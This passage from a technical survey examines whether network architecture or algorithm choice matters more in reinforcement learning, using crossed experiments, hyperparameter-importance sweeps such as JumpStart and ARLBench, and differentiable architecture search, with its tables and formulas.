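| | Large, residual | 5 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| AntMaze | Standard | 2 | 59.2 | 35.3 | 31.0 |
| | Large, plain | 5 | 69.1 | 45.6 | 33.4 |
| | Large, residual | 5 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 50.7 |
| ExoRL | Standard | 2 | 61.4 | 63.3 | 75.0 |
| | Large, plain | 10 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 81.9 |

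On the mixed data, the three algorithms score within about 2 points of each other with the standard network, and the larger plain network adds 20 to 24 points to each. By this report's own calculation, which applies the variance formula to these six scores, the network accounts for 98% of the variation and the algorithm for 1%.

Extra critics account for very little of this. Going from two critics to five in the large plain network adds less than 1 point to IQL and TD3+BC and about 3 to AWAC. Of these tests, only MOOD separates the effect of network size from that of extra critics. In the others, the larger networks also have five or ten critics, so the table gives only an upper limit on the effect of size, assuming that extra critics do no harm.

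Outside MOOD, Cetin and colleagues' results mostly don't support their conclusion that scale matters more than algorithmic considerations. On D4RL locomotion, the best and worst algorithms are 6 points apart with the standard network, and no algorithm gains more than 4.5 points from a larger one. On ExoRL, the gap between algorithms is nearly 14 points and the largest gain is about 8. The AntMaze results are mixed. The gap is 28 points, and the residual network adds 29 points to AWAC, 20 to TD3+BC and only 6 to IQL.

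Algorithmic changes can also have large effects. Cetin and colleagues tried sampling 50 actions from the trained agent's policy and playing the one with the highest critic value. On AntMaze, this raised the score of IQL with the residual network from 65 to 77, a larger gain than IQL got from either of the larger networks. On locomotion, it lowered the score by about 15 points.

Even on MOOD, the result depends on which algorithms are compared. The three algorithms are close relatives, and two of them have the same actor update. Cetin and colleagues also ran plain TD3, which has no protection against overrating actions that aren't in the data. The larger plain network lowered TD3's average from 60 to 51. Including TD3 raises the algorithm's share from 1% to 56% and lowers the network's from 98% to 23%, with the interaction and noise making up the remaining 21%. TD3 isn't a sensible choice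 for offline learning, so there is a good case for leaving it out, but then the result applies only to choosing among sensible offline algorithms.

The humanoid alone accounts for 75% to 85% of each algorithm's improvement with the larger network on the mixed data. On the other three bodies, the larger network adds 4 to 7 points on average, while the algorithms' averages differ by only 2 points. But the algorithms can differ more on a single body. On the four-legged robot, IQL beats AWAC by 14 points with the standard network.

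### Swapping networks between MPO, AWR and SAC

Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much online algorithms depend on the networks that their developers gave them. They showed that MPO, AWR and SAC can all be derived from one objective. MPO and AWR first compute an improved policy

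$$q(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(G(s,a)/\eta\big)$$

where $G$ is the Q-value in MPO and the advantage in AWR, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the policy shifts towards good actions. They then fit the actor to $q$. SAC skips this step and adjusts the actor directly.

AWR, SAC and MPO came with networks of different sizes. AWR's small network has layers of 128 and 64 units for both policy and value. SAC's medium network has two layers of 256 units for both. MPO's large network has the same policy network as SAC's, but its value network has layers of 512, 512 and 256 units. Furuta and colleagues ran all nine combinations of algorithm and network on six MuJoCo tasks. The table shows two of the tasks, with each algorithm's own network in bold.

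| Algorithm | Ant, small | Ant, medium | Ant, large | Humanoid, small | Humanoid, medium | Humanoid, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3290 | **5532** | 7495 | 7724 | **8081** | 8255 |
| MPO | 3587 | 5192 | **6584** | 4745 | 6015 | **5709** |
| AWR | **1127** | 413 | 35 | **5573** | 3849 | 665 |

Switching from the small to the large network more than doubles SAC's score on Ant and reduces AWR's to almost zero. On Humanoid, AWR's score falls from 5573 to 665, while SAC's barely changes.

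The algorithm still has the largest main effect. Calculated for this report from the five tasks with complete scores, the algorithm's share of the variation is 57% to 77%, and the network's is 1% to 17%. HalfCheetah is excluded because MPO with the medium network diverged, leaving no score to average. Interaction and noise account for the remaining 13% to 42%, which is more than the network's main effect on every task except Swimmer. On Humanoid, noise explains less than half of this remainder even if the printed margins are standard errors, the reading that implies the most noise. On Walker2d, where the remainder is 42%, noise could explain most of it.

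The network's share looks so small because it is averaged over algorithms. On Humanoid, switching from the small network to the large one improves SAC's results a little and MPO's somewhat more, but ruins AWR's. These effects partly cancel in the average, which hides how much the choice of network matters for AWR.

Furuta and colleagues conclude that network size transfers poorly between these algorithms but better for PPO and TRPO. The claim about PPO is hard to reconcile with its collapse on Hopper in Henderson and colleagues' table. The finding of poor transfer also has a caveat, because the experiment swapped only network sizes. AWR with a large network and a retuned learning rate might score much higher than 665.

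Furuta and colleagues had more success moving other parts of MPO's network. MPO uses layer normalization and ELU, an activation similar to ReLU but smooth for negative inputs. Removing layer normalization from MPO lowered its score on all six tasks. Adding it to SAC raised SAC's score on Ant from 5532 to 7349, above MPO's. They call both components transferable, but layer normalization left SAC's score on Humanoid about the same and lowered its average on the other four tasks. The evidence that layer normalization helps SAC on these six tasks is therefore mainly the large gain on Ant.

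For SAC, using the lower of two critics' estimates mattered far more than the size of the network. When Furuta and colleagues gave SAC a single critic instead, its score on Humanoid fell from 8081 to 768, whereas the three network sizes they tested gave scores between 7724 and 8255. Using the lower estimate made little difference to MPO on most tasks, and BRO does better without it, though BRO averages two critics rather than using just one.

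### Layer normalization and depth in offline learning

A change to the network sometimes helps one algorithm but does nothing for another, or harms it. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested 20 implementation choices on the D4RL locomotion tasks with IQL, CQL and CRR. CQL trains its critic to give low values to actions outside the data, and CRR is a weighted imitation method much like AWAC.

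Layer normalization raised CRR's score by 18.8% but lowered CQL's by 2.5% and IQL's by 2.4%. The gain for CRR is large enough to change the ranking. After tuning, CRR reached a total of 702 over nine datasets, just ahead of IQL's 692, but without layer normalization it would have reached about 590. The two losses are much less certain, because 2.5% is about 2 points per dataset and each average comes from three seeds. Kang and colleagues recommend layer normalization as a starting point for new algorithms.

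The clearest reversals in their study came from changing settings other than the architecture. Rescaling the rewards improved IQL by 17.2% but made CRR and CQL about 8% worse. Lowering the actor's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0001 improved CRR and CQL but made IQL 14.4% worse. An algorithm's performance can therefore depend as much on these settings as on the network it came with.

For depth, the best evidence comes from the developers of ReBRAC, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. ReBRAC uses three hidden layers where its predecessor TD3+BC uses two. They removed the extra layer from ReBRAC's actor and critic, and separately added one to TD3+BC. On AntMaze, the average scores over four seeds were:

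| | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 27.9 | 44.1 |
| ReBRAC | 18.1 | 75.3 |

Adding the third layer raises TD3+BC's score by 16 points and ReBRAC's by 57, an interaction of 41 points. ReBRAC leads by 31 points with three layers and trails by 10 with two. The two-layer ranking is uncertain because TD3+BC's score drops to 18.5 with the penalty strength from its original paper, but ReBRAC's much larger gain from the third layer is harder to dismiss.

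The layer made little difference on other tasks. Removing it lowered ReBRAC's score on the MuJoCo datasets from 80.6 to 78.5 and raised it on Adroit from 58.0 to 59.0. An experimenter who tested only MuJoCo's walking robots would have concluded that depth is unimportant.

ReBRAC also needs more than depth to do well on AntMaze. Lowering the discount factor from 0.999 to the usual 0.99 reduces the score to 21.0, about as much as removing the layer does, and removing layer normalization reduces it to zero. Raising the discount factor in TD3+BC did not help at all. These parts seem to depend on each other, so how much improvement is attributed to each depends on the order in which they are added.

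Tarasov and colleagues also trained ReBRAC on AntMaze with up to six layers. Adding layers sometimes improved results up to the fifth, but adding a sixth never did. On average, four layers in the critic and three in the actor worked best, though this varied by maze.

### Newer crossed experiments

All these studies date from 2021 to 2024, and most came before BRO and SimBa. The network that Furuta and colleagues call large is small by current standards. On Ant, its value network has about 0.45 million weights, a tenth of the total in SimBa's default networks. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how MPO or AWR would perform with a modern, normalized network.

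Kim and colleagues ran a newer crossed experiment in 2026, using a dog-standing task. V-Simba's network came first under both DDPG and SAC, so on that one task the best network didn't depend on the algorithm.

*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) crosses a plain network and a GRU, a network with memory, with PPO and SAC, replacing SAC with DQN on two tasks with discrete actions. Its purpose, though, is to test whether causal emergence, roughly the extent to which a system's overall state explains more than its separate parts do, is associated with reward. The GRU version adds a block to the plain network, so it has more parameters as well as memory, and the study does not try to equalize the two networks to compare their performance.

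### Whose network to use

Giving every algorithm the same network can decide which one wins. Experimenters often do this because it seems fair, but the shared network was developed together with one of the algorithms. On Ant, MPO beats SAC by about 1,050 points when each uses its own network, but SAC wins by about 900 when both use MPO's. On Humanoid, AWR beats MPO by about 800 points when both use AWR's small network, but loses by about 5,000 when both use MPO's large one.

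A shared network doesn't always favour the algorithm it came from. In the Ant example, MPO loses to SAC when both use MPO's network. Sharing a network can bias the comparison, but the direction of the bias is difficult to predict without running the crossed experiment.

The AntMaze results of Cetin and colleagues are a second example. IQL leads AWAC by 24 points with either the standard network or the large plain one, but by less than 1 point with the residual network. If each algorithm uses the network that suits it best, the lead is about 4 points. All four comparisons are defensible, and a paper would normally report only one.

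A fixed network can also help an algorithm on some tasks and hurt it on others. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) found in *CORL*, a library of offline algorithms, that CQL needs five hidden layers in its critic to work on AntMaze but performs worse on other tasks at that depth. A benchmark with a single depth for all tasks would therefore make CQL look weak on some of them, whichever depth it used.

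The SimBa comparisons mostly let each algorithm keep its own network. This avoids testing an algorithm with a network chosen for another, but it again mixes the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the network. To judge a claim about learning rules, a reader needs to see how the algorithms rank under more than one network.

### Language models

In reinforcement learning on language models, the base model takes the place of the network. Training starts with a model already trained on a huge amount of text and adjusts it using rewards, such as those for correct answers to mathematics problems. GRPO, a widely used method, has no critic, so explanations that rely on a critic learning from its own estimates don't apply. There is therefore less reason to expect the gains that better critics brought in robot control.

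There is still evidence that the algorithm and the architecture interact. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes how GRPO can break down on mixture-of-experts models. These models route each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of their many subnetworks. GRPO compares each token's new and old probabilities, much as PPO does for actions. If an update changes the routing, a token's probability can jump even though the weights have barely changed.

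GSPO, a later method, uses one ratio for the whole answer instead:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $|y|$ its length in tokens. Suppose one token in an answer of 100 becomes five times as likely and the others stay the same. GRPO sees a ratio of 5 for that token, while GSPO's ratio for the answer is $5^{1/100}$, or about 1.016. According to Verma, this change stops the collapse. A model without experts has no routing to change, so that part of GSPO's advantage depends on the architecture.

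Comparing base models is a much weaker test of architecture than comparing untrained networks. Verma's book compares a dense model with 14 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Such models differ in size as well as architecture, and often in training data. One may have been trained on more mathematics before the reinforcement learning began. To isolate architecture, an experimenter would have to pretrain two designs on the same data to a similar level of skill, then train both with each algorithm.

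## Large sweeps and the rank of architecture among other settings

A crossed experiment compares a few hand-picked networks, whereas a sweep trains one algorithm with hundreds of configurations that differ in many settings at once. A statistical analysis then estimates how much each setting affected the score. It can rank architecture against the learning rate, the discount factor and other settings only if the sweep varied the architecture, and most of the large sweeps varied it very little.

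### How a sweep produces importance scores

The standard method is functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). It starts from a list of trained configurations with their scores and takes three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the score from the settings, usually a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The model fills in the configurations that nobody trained.
2. Fix one setting at one value and average the predicted scores over all values of the other settings. Doing this for every value of the setting gives a curve.
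3. Divide the variance of the curve by the variance of all predicted scores.

In symbols, the importance of setting $d$ is

$$I_d = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\bar f_d(x_d)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big)}, \qquad \bar f_d(x_d) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x) \mid x_d\right]$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted score of configuration $x$. This is the variance share of a main effect, calculated from a model's predictions because no sweep covers every combination. Applying the same steps to two settings together, and subtracting what each contributes alone, gives the importance of their interaction.

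Suppose a sweep varies only the width of the network and the learning rate, with these scores:

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 50 | 90 |
| Large network | 90 | 10 |

The two widths average 70 and 50, and so do the two learning rates. Each setting therefore has an importance of 9%, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 82%. An experimenter who looked at each setting alone would conclude that neither matters much, although a bad combination lowers the score by 80 points.

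Omi and colleagues used a simpler measure for JumpStart, their sweep of offline methods. For each method and dataset, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation $\rho_h$ between each setting $h$ and the score, which is 1 if the score always rises with the setting and −1 if it always falls. They then divided its size by the total:

$$s_h = \frac{|\rho_h|}{\sum_j |\rho_j|}$$

In the example above, the two correlations are equal, so each setting gets a share of 50% and the interaction gets nothing.

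### What the scores can miss

Rank correlation can also miss an effect that peaks at a middle value. If five increasing learning rates give scores of 0, 50, 100, 50 and 0, the correlation is zero, while functional ANOVA would attribute all the variation in score to the learning rate. Learning rates often behave like this, because training is slow when the rate is too low and unstable when it is too high. JumpStart's measure therefore probably understates the importance of the learning rate more than that of settings whose effect runs in one direction.

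The shares $s_h$ are not shares of variance either. A correlation of 0.4 explains about four times as much variance in the ranks as a correlation of 0.2, but gets only twice the share. Settings with no effect also get a share, because with 200 trials their correlations would still typically be about 0.05 in either direction (original calculation, assuming independent trials).

The same problem affects how concentrated the importance looks. For one method with 12 settings, Omi and colleagues report that the top three account for a median of 74.5% of the total, compared with 25% for an even split. But the three largest of 12 purely random correlations would account for about half, so the importance is still concentrated, but less than the comparison suggests.

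Like any variance share, these measures depend on the search range. If each doubling of a network's width adds 10 points, a sweep that covers four doublings will attribute four times as much variance to width as a sweep that covers two. Wide ranges also include many configurations that nobody would use. Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026), in *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, point out that these poor configurations distort attempts to measure what matters among good ones. Their method builds on an earlier one, PED-ANOVA, which compares the very best runs with the merely good ones. For example, if half of the good runs but 80% of the very best runs use the wider network, width matters at that level.

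Architecture is also hard to analyze because some settings exist only for certain values of others. For example, a three-layer network has no fourth-layer width. If deep networks score worse because of their depth, a standard analysis may attribute the difference to the fourth layer's width. Baba and colleagues prove that PED-ANOVA's measure always assigns the dependent setting at least as much variance as the setting that determines whether it exists. Their correction counts only differences between configurations in which the dependent setting plays the same role, such as networks that all have a fourth layer.

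### Which architecture settings JumpStart varied

JumpStart contains 162,864 policies from ten methods and 114 datasets, half of them for continuous control and half for Atari games. Training took nearly a million GPU-hours. Most combinations of method and dataset have about 200 configurations, each trained once. Omi and colleagues chose the configurations partly at random and partly with a search method that favours promising regions.

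Four of the methods, BCQ, CQL, IQL and ReBRAC, train critics. BCQ keeps the agent's actions close to those in the dataset. The other six learn to predict the dataset's actions:

- **BC** (behaviour cloning) does this with ordinary supervised learning, and **BCP** does the same after filtering out the worst data.
- **DT** (Decision Transformer) predicts the next action from recent steps and a desired return.
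- **ACT**, **VQ-BeT** and **Diffusion Policy** predict short sequences of actions. ACT and VQ-BeT use transformers, the type of network behind language models, and Diffusion Policy generates actions by gradually removing noise.

The table lists the architecture settings in each search space and the most influential setting in continuous control. A dash means that Omi and colleagues don't single one out in their discussion.

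| Method | Architecture settings varied | Leading setting, continuous control |
|---|---|---|
| BC, BCP | Hidden units: 128, 256 or 512 | – |
| DT | Hidden units: 128 or 256; layers: 2 to 5; attention heads: 1, 2 or 4 | Hidden units |
| BCQ | Number of critics: 1 to 4 | Discount factor |
| CQL | Number of critics: 1 to 4 | Threshold in the conservative loss |
| IQL | Number of critics: 1 to 4 | – |
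| ReBRAC | Number of critics: 1 to 4 | Strength of the actor's penalty |
| ACT, VQ-BeT | None | Learning rate |
| Diffusion Policy | None | Number of diffusion steps |

Of the seven methods with a named top setting, only DT has an architecture setting in first place. This is the broadest evidence against the claim that architecture generally matters most. But width could rank first for only three of the ten methods, because it was not varied for the others. Depth was varied only for DT, and no method's sweep included activations, normalization layers or residual connections, which made the largest differences in the experiments with SimBa and BRO.

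The ranges were also uneven. The learning rate varied by a factor of 1,000 for most methods, while width varied by a factor of four for BC and BCP and two for DT. The larger networks that helped so much in Cetin and colleagues' offline experiments had up to five layers of 1,024 units, whereas BC was tested only with two layers of at most 512 units.

Omi and colleagues checked whether their ranges were too narrow by counting how often the best trials had a setting near the edge of its range. This happened hardly more often than expected, but the check seems to have left out width. For BC, 34% of all trials had a setting within 5% of an edge, which is what its four continuous settings would produce on their own. Including width would have raised the figure to at least two thirds, since 128 and 512 are both edges. To check whether the ranges were too wide, they removed 10% and then 25% of the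 runs at the boundaries, and every method's leading setting stayed the same.

In continuous control, width ranked first among the settings for DT even though it was only doubled. The measure may partly explain this if DT's scores peak at an intermediate learning rate. Functional ANOVA could test this using the settings and scores that Omi and colleagues have released for every policy.

### Atari, where the learning rate leads

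For all five methods that Omi and colleagues ran on Atari, the learning rate has the most influence. The correlations below are medians over 54 games:

| Method | Learning rate | Architecture settings | Rank of best architecture setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.233 | Hidden units 0.097 | 3rd of 6 |
| BCP | 0.233 | Hidden units 0.079 | 6th of 7 |
| DT | 0.465 | Hidden units 0.191, heads 0.101, layers 0.092 | 2nd of 9 |
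| BCQ | 0.234 | Number of critics 0.066 | 6th of 6 |
| CQL | 0.655 | Number of critics 0.109 | 3rd of 5 |

A setting with no effect would score about 0.05, so the number of critics in BCQ has almost no measurable effect, and width has only a small effect in BC and BCP. The measure tends to understate the learning rate's lead, so that lead is unlikely to be an artifact of the measure. For DT, the learning rate explains about six times as much of the variance in ranks as width does.

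The ranking also depends on how the settings are grouped. DT's hidden units, heads and layers have median shares of 12.5%, 7.3% and 7.8%, which add up to roughly 28%, close to the learning rate's 31%, although medians don't add exactly and each share includes some noise. Dividing architecture into several settings makes each one rank lower than architecture would as a whole. The optimizer is also divided, and counting gradient clipping and weight decay with the learning rate would add another 13 or 14 points to its share.

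In continuous control, the most important setting often depends on the dataset as well as the method. For ACT, the learning rate matters most overall, but the number of actions the agent takes before predicting again matters more on some maze, kitchen and humanoid datasets. A ranking of settings from one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

### Architecture hidden in the names of the methods

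The largest architectural differences in JumpStart are between its methods, and the importance scores can't measure those differences. BCP uses a small fully connected network, ACT and DT use transformers, and Diffusion Policy uses a U-Net, a convolutional network that compresses its input and then expands it.

On AntMaze, BC reaches an IQM of 0.22 and ACT reaches 0.88, where 1 is the average return in the dataset. Both learn from the dataset's actions without using rewards, so their learning rules are more alike than those of BC and CQL. ACT uses a transformer, but it also predicts several actions at once and has an extra loss term. If methods are classified by name, the 0.66-point gap is an effect of the algorithm. Under the narrow definition, some of the gap is probably due to architecture, but JumpStart doesn't include ACT with a small network or BC with a transformer, so we can't tell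 how much.

On the 28 MuJoCo datasets, by contrast, seven of the ten methods have IQMs between 1.017 and 1.035 after tuning. These include plain BC and methods with transformers or critics. Most tuned agents do about as well as the policy that produced the data, which leaves little variation for algorithm or architecture to explain.

### Seeds, tuning and rankings in JumpStart

JumpStart's 92% figure is the share of cases in which scores varied more across configurations than across seeds. The comparison is slightly biased towards that result because Omi and colleagues measured seed variation by running a configuration near the top of each sweep five times, and *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* reports that seed variation is largest among middling configurations, at least in online learning.

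Each configuration in the sweep ran only once. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so many of the differences there may be due to luck. A narrow win for one architecture in that group is weak evidence that it performs better.

Tuning raises scores a great deal. For six of the methods on 25 environments, the default settings of d3rlpy, a library for offline learning, gave an IQM of 0.47, compared with 0.93 for the best quarter of configurations in the sweep. Omi and colleagues built new defaults by pooling the best 10% of trials from other environments and taking the median of each setting. These defaults achieved about half of the improvement, with an IQM of 0.70, without tuning on the target environment. The gain comes from changing all the settings together, so it doesn't show how much architecture contributed.

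Tuning can also change which method scores higher. With the original code and the published or closest available settings, BCQ scored higher than IQL over 49 datasets, but after tuning, IQL did better on both IQM and the average shortfall from expert performance. The tuned versions use different implementations, and Omi and colleagues say they gave methods without a width search networks comparable to Cetin and colleagues' larger ones. Some of the reversal may therefore come from the code or the network rather than the tuning.

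In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score comes within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the methods takes longer to settle. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking is fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores keep rising. Finding a good configuration and finding out which method is best can therefore require quite different numbers of trials.

After tuning, ACT ranks first overall in continuous control, but BCQ leads on the point-mass mazes, DT on the Adroit robot-hand tasks, and IQL on MuJoCo when ranked by interquartile mean (IQM). On Atari, BCP has the highest IQM at 0.986, compared with 0.953 for BC, but their confidence intervals overlap widely. CQL ranks last in continuous control and third of five on Atari.

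The choice of datasets can change which method ranks first, even when every method is well tuned. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 continuous-control datasets. A method other than the overall winner came first on both summary measures in 25% of subsets with 10 datasets and 15% of those with 20. Rankings also agreed poorly between data from different sources, such as humans, trained agents and scripted controllers, with an average Kendall's tau of about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. A gain from a new network on a dozen datasets could likewise disappear on another dozen.

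### Online sweeps

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2020) was an early large sweep of online methods. According to Omi and colleagues, Andrychowicz's team trained tens of thousands of agents, varied more than 50 choices, and found that low-level details can matter as much as the algorithm. The details Omi and colleagues mention are how the policy is initialized, whether observations are normalized, and how the network's outputs define a distribution over actions. All three are closely related to the network, but none concerns its width or depth. If input normalization counts as part of the architecture, as it does in the SimBa experiments, the finding is partly evidence that architecture matters.

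*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* swept settings of PPO, DQN and SAC on small control tasks, grid worlds and simulated robots, with five seeds each. Almost every setting mattered on at least one task, and the worst value of a setting scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. Yet in a functional ANOVA, one or two settings accounted for most of the importance on each task, and these changed between tasks. For PPO, the most important setting was the learning rate on Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing upwards, and the clipping range on the pendulum. On the grid worlds it was λ, which controls how far PPO's advantage estimates rely on the critic.

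Width and depth have no rank in that study, because it explicitly leaves architecture out of scope and keeps the networks fixed.

The study also shows how misleading scores on the tuning seeds can be. It tuned PPO on Acrobot with three search methods, each with a budget of ten full training runs, and then tested the chosen configurations on ten new seeds. DEHB, an evolutionary search, tries many configurations briefly and trains the promising ones for longer, while random search draws configurations at random. The table leaves out the third method, PB2, which adjusts the settings of a group of agents during training and did poorly on both tuning and new seeds. Lower scores are better, and an agent that never succeeds scores 500.

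| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With one, three or five tuning seeds, DEHB looks better on the tuning seeds but does much worse on new ones. DEHB doesn't always have this problem, and random search can have it too. On the HalfCheetah robot, with a budget of 64 runs, random search fell from 7,891 on the tuning seeds to 950 on new seeds (higher is better), while DEHB fell only from 8,202 to 8,039. Using more tuning seeds didn't reliably help, because each configuration then takes more compute to evaluate and the search becomes harder. A network picked from a sweep could also do much worse on new seeds.

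Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) swept the same three algorithms more systematically in *ARLBench*. They trained 256 configurations with ten seeds each, on 21 environments for PPO, 13 for DQN and 8 for SAC, totalling more than 100,000 runs. The configurations evenly covered the space of 10 to 13 settings. Functional ANOVA again found few important settings. On average, about 2.2 settings per environment had an importance of at least 5% for PPO, 2.5 for DQN and 1.9 for SAC.

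The two studies differ on interactions. The 2023 study found almost no complex interactions in its plots for the pendulum and Acrobot. In ARLBench, between 1.0 and 1.6 interactions per environment reached the 5% mark, depending on the algorithm, which made them more than half as common as important single settings. For DQN on a pole-balancing task, some configurations that almost failed were right next to very good ones. ARLBench covers far more environments, so its result deserves more weight. The interactions it found mean that tuning one setting at a time can miss good combinations.

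The problem with dependent settings that Baba and colleagues describe may affect some of ARLBench's importance scores. In its DQN and SAC sweeps, three replay memory settings matter only when the agent samples important experiences more often than others, and another setting matters only when the agent uses a separate target network. PPO's search space has no such dependencies.

ARLBench does not rank width or depth either, although its software lets users change the architecture. Becktepe and colleagues left out settings that affect training time so that all runs would need similar computing power, and larger networks usually take longer to train. Architecture is therefore missing from the list of important settings because of the study's design, and its absence is not evidence that it has little effect.

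The newer online sweep by Kleuker and colleagues treats each configuration as a whole when it divides up the variance, so it can't separate the effect of the network from that of the learning rate. The closest online evidence on how network size ranks is still the BRO study's grid of critic sizes and replay ratios, where size helped more. But that grid compares size with only one other setting, and it doesn't vary the learning rate, which often ranked first in JumpStart.

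## How architecture searches are run and reported

The large sweeps mostly held the network fixed and varied everything else, and architecture searches do the reverse. In a search by hand, researchers try designs, keep what works and publish the winner. SimBa and BRO both came from searches of this kind. In an automated search, researchers list the allowed networks and a program chooses among them. Readers can see from that list what the search covered, but after a search by hand they may see only the winner and a few variants.

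### The parts of an automated search

The search space is the set of networks that the program can build. Three depths, three widths and three activations give a space of 27 networks. In larger spaces, the program usually varies the design of a cell, a small block of operations that repeats throughout the network. A cell with four internal nodes can have hundreds of thousands of versions.

The search strategy determines which candidate architecture is tested next. It can be as simple as random sampling, or it can use the scores of earlier candidates.

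The program also has to evaluate each candidate. Full training is the most reliable way and the most expensive, so many searches use smaller networks, shorter runs or a measure that needs no training at all. These shortcuts can mislead. Lee and colleagues developed a training-free measure to explain SimBa's results, not to search with, but it shows the risk. They give a network random weights, compute its output at 90,000 points on a plane, and use a Fourier transform to split the resulting picture into waves of different frequencies. The function's complexity is the average frequency,

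$$c(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

where $\tilde f(k)$ is the strength of the waves at frequency $k$. The simplicity score is $1/c(f)$, averaged over 100 sets of random weights. Across 12 architectures of nearly equal size, it had a correlation of 0.54 with the return on the dog and humanoid tasks, or 0.79 among those that normalize their inputs. Nine of the 12 were SimBa or variants of it, so this is weaker evidence than 12 unrelated designs would give. And removing SimBa's input normalization raised the simplicity score while the return fell considerably. A search guided by this score would have thrown out one of SimBa's most useful parts.

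### Differentiable search

Differentiable search avoids training candidates one by one. It trains a single large network, the supernet, that contains all the candidate operations at once. Miao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning*, applied DARTS, a method of this kind from image classification, to PPO, Rainbow and SAC. Each connection in a supernet cell computes a weighted mixture of the candidates:

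$$\bar o(x) = \sum_{o} p_o\, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $o$ runs over the operations, and the $\alpha_o$ are adjustable numbers. If three operations have $\alpha$ values of 0, 0 and 2, their shares of the mixture are 11%, 11% and 79%. The search then takes three steps:

1. Train the supernet with the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, adjusting the network's weights and the $\alpha$ values together.
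2. On each connection, keep only the operation with the largest share. Then drop all but the strongest connections into each node.
3. Train the resulting network from scratch and report its score.

Miao and colleagues used two search spaces. The one for PPO includes several kinds of convolution and pooling, and has about 400 billion possible cells. The one for Rainbow and SAC has about 300,000 possible cells, built from a 3×3 convolution, ReLU, tanh, passing the input on unchanged, and cutting the connection.

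The $\alpha$ values are adjusted to reduce the loss, which may not increase the return, the measure the experimenter cares about. In image classification, loss and accuracy are closely related. But a reinforcement-learning agent that collects only poor experience can fit that experience perfectly and still score badly. PPO's loss also includes terms for the critic and for exploration that are not part of the final score.

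Miao and colleagues found that the $\alpha$ values nevertheless carry useful information. On Dodgeball, a Procgen game, PPO's supernet came to favour 3×3 over 5×5 convolutions. When they built ordinary networks with each size, the 3×3 version had a return of 15.1 and the 5×5 version 13.2, a gap within the spread between runs. When they trained on only 200 levels and tested on unseen ones, the returns were further apart, at 10.2 and 5.9. Freezing all shares at equal values cut the return of Rainbow's supernet from 3.1 to 0.9.

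The search can also fail. In one of two supernet runs on Dodgeball, the supernet learned little, and step 2 produced a cell full of tanh activations that couldn't learn the game. Repeating step 3 with three seeds measures how much training varies for one chosen network, but not how much the choice of network varies between searches.

### The 250% figure

Miao and colleagues report that their search reaches up to 250% of the performance of IMPALA-CNN at about three times the computation. IMPALA-CNN is a manually designed convolutional network with residual connections from 2018 and a strong baseline on Procgen. The 250% comes from one Rainbow search across all 16 Procgen games but applies only to selected games. The comparison plots eight of the 16 and uses deeper networks than most of the other tests "to emphasize comparison differences".

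The threefold increase in GPU time covers only the supernet, which took 1.5 GPU-days with Rainbow, compared with 0.5 for IMPALA-CNN. The network that the supernet yields then has to be trained from scratch. The comparison also leaves out the work of designing IMPALA-CNN by hand.

A separate search for each game gave much more modest results. The table shows normalized scores averaged over all 16 games. The Rainbow averages were calculated for this report from the per-game scores.

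| Algorithm | IMPALA-CNN | Differentiable search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Rainbow | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

On average, the searched networks scored the same as the manual design under PPO and slightly lower under Rainbow. Ratios also exaggerate gains over a low baseline. With Rainbow on Coinrun, the searched network scored 0.21 and IMPALA-CNN scored 0.06, which is a ratio of 3.5 but a difference of only 0.15. On Miner, the searched network scored −0.03 and IMPALA-CNN scored 0.35.

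### Random search as the control

If an automated search finds a network that beats the manual design, the search strategy may be good, or the space may contain so many good networks that almost any network drawn from it would have won. Random search over the same space, with the same budget and evaluation, separates the two explanations. Its gain over the manual design is due to the space, and any further gain from the automated search is due to the strategy.

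With PPO, random search scored 0.22 below IMPALA-CNN, and the differentiable strategy made up that difference, so the search as a whole gave about no average improvement over the usual network. The choice among cells within the search space still changed the score a lot, though some of those cells have no nonlinear operation at all.

The result of a random search also depends on how many networks it tries. Miao and colleagues allowed it three cells per game, which took about as long as training one PPO supernet. If one cell in 20 is good, three random draws have a 14% chance of including a good one, while 60 draws have a 95% chance. Giving each strategy equal time is a fair way to compare them, but three random cells provide little evidence about the best networks in the space.

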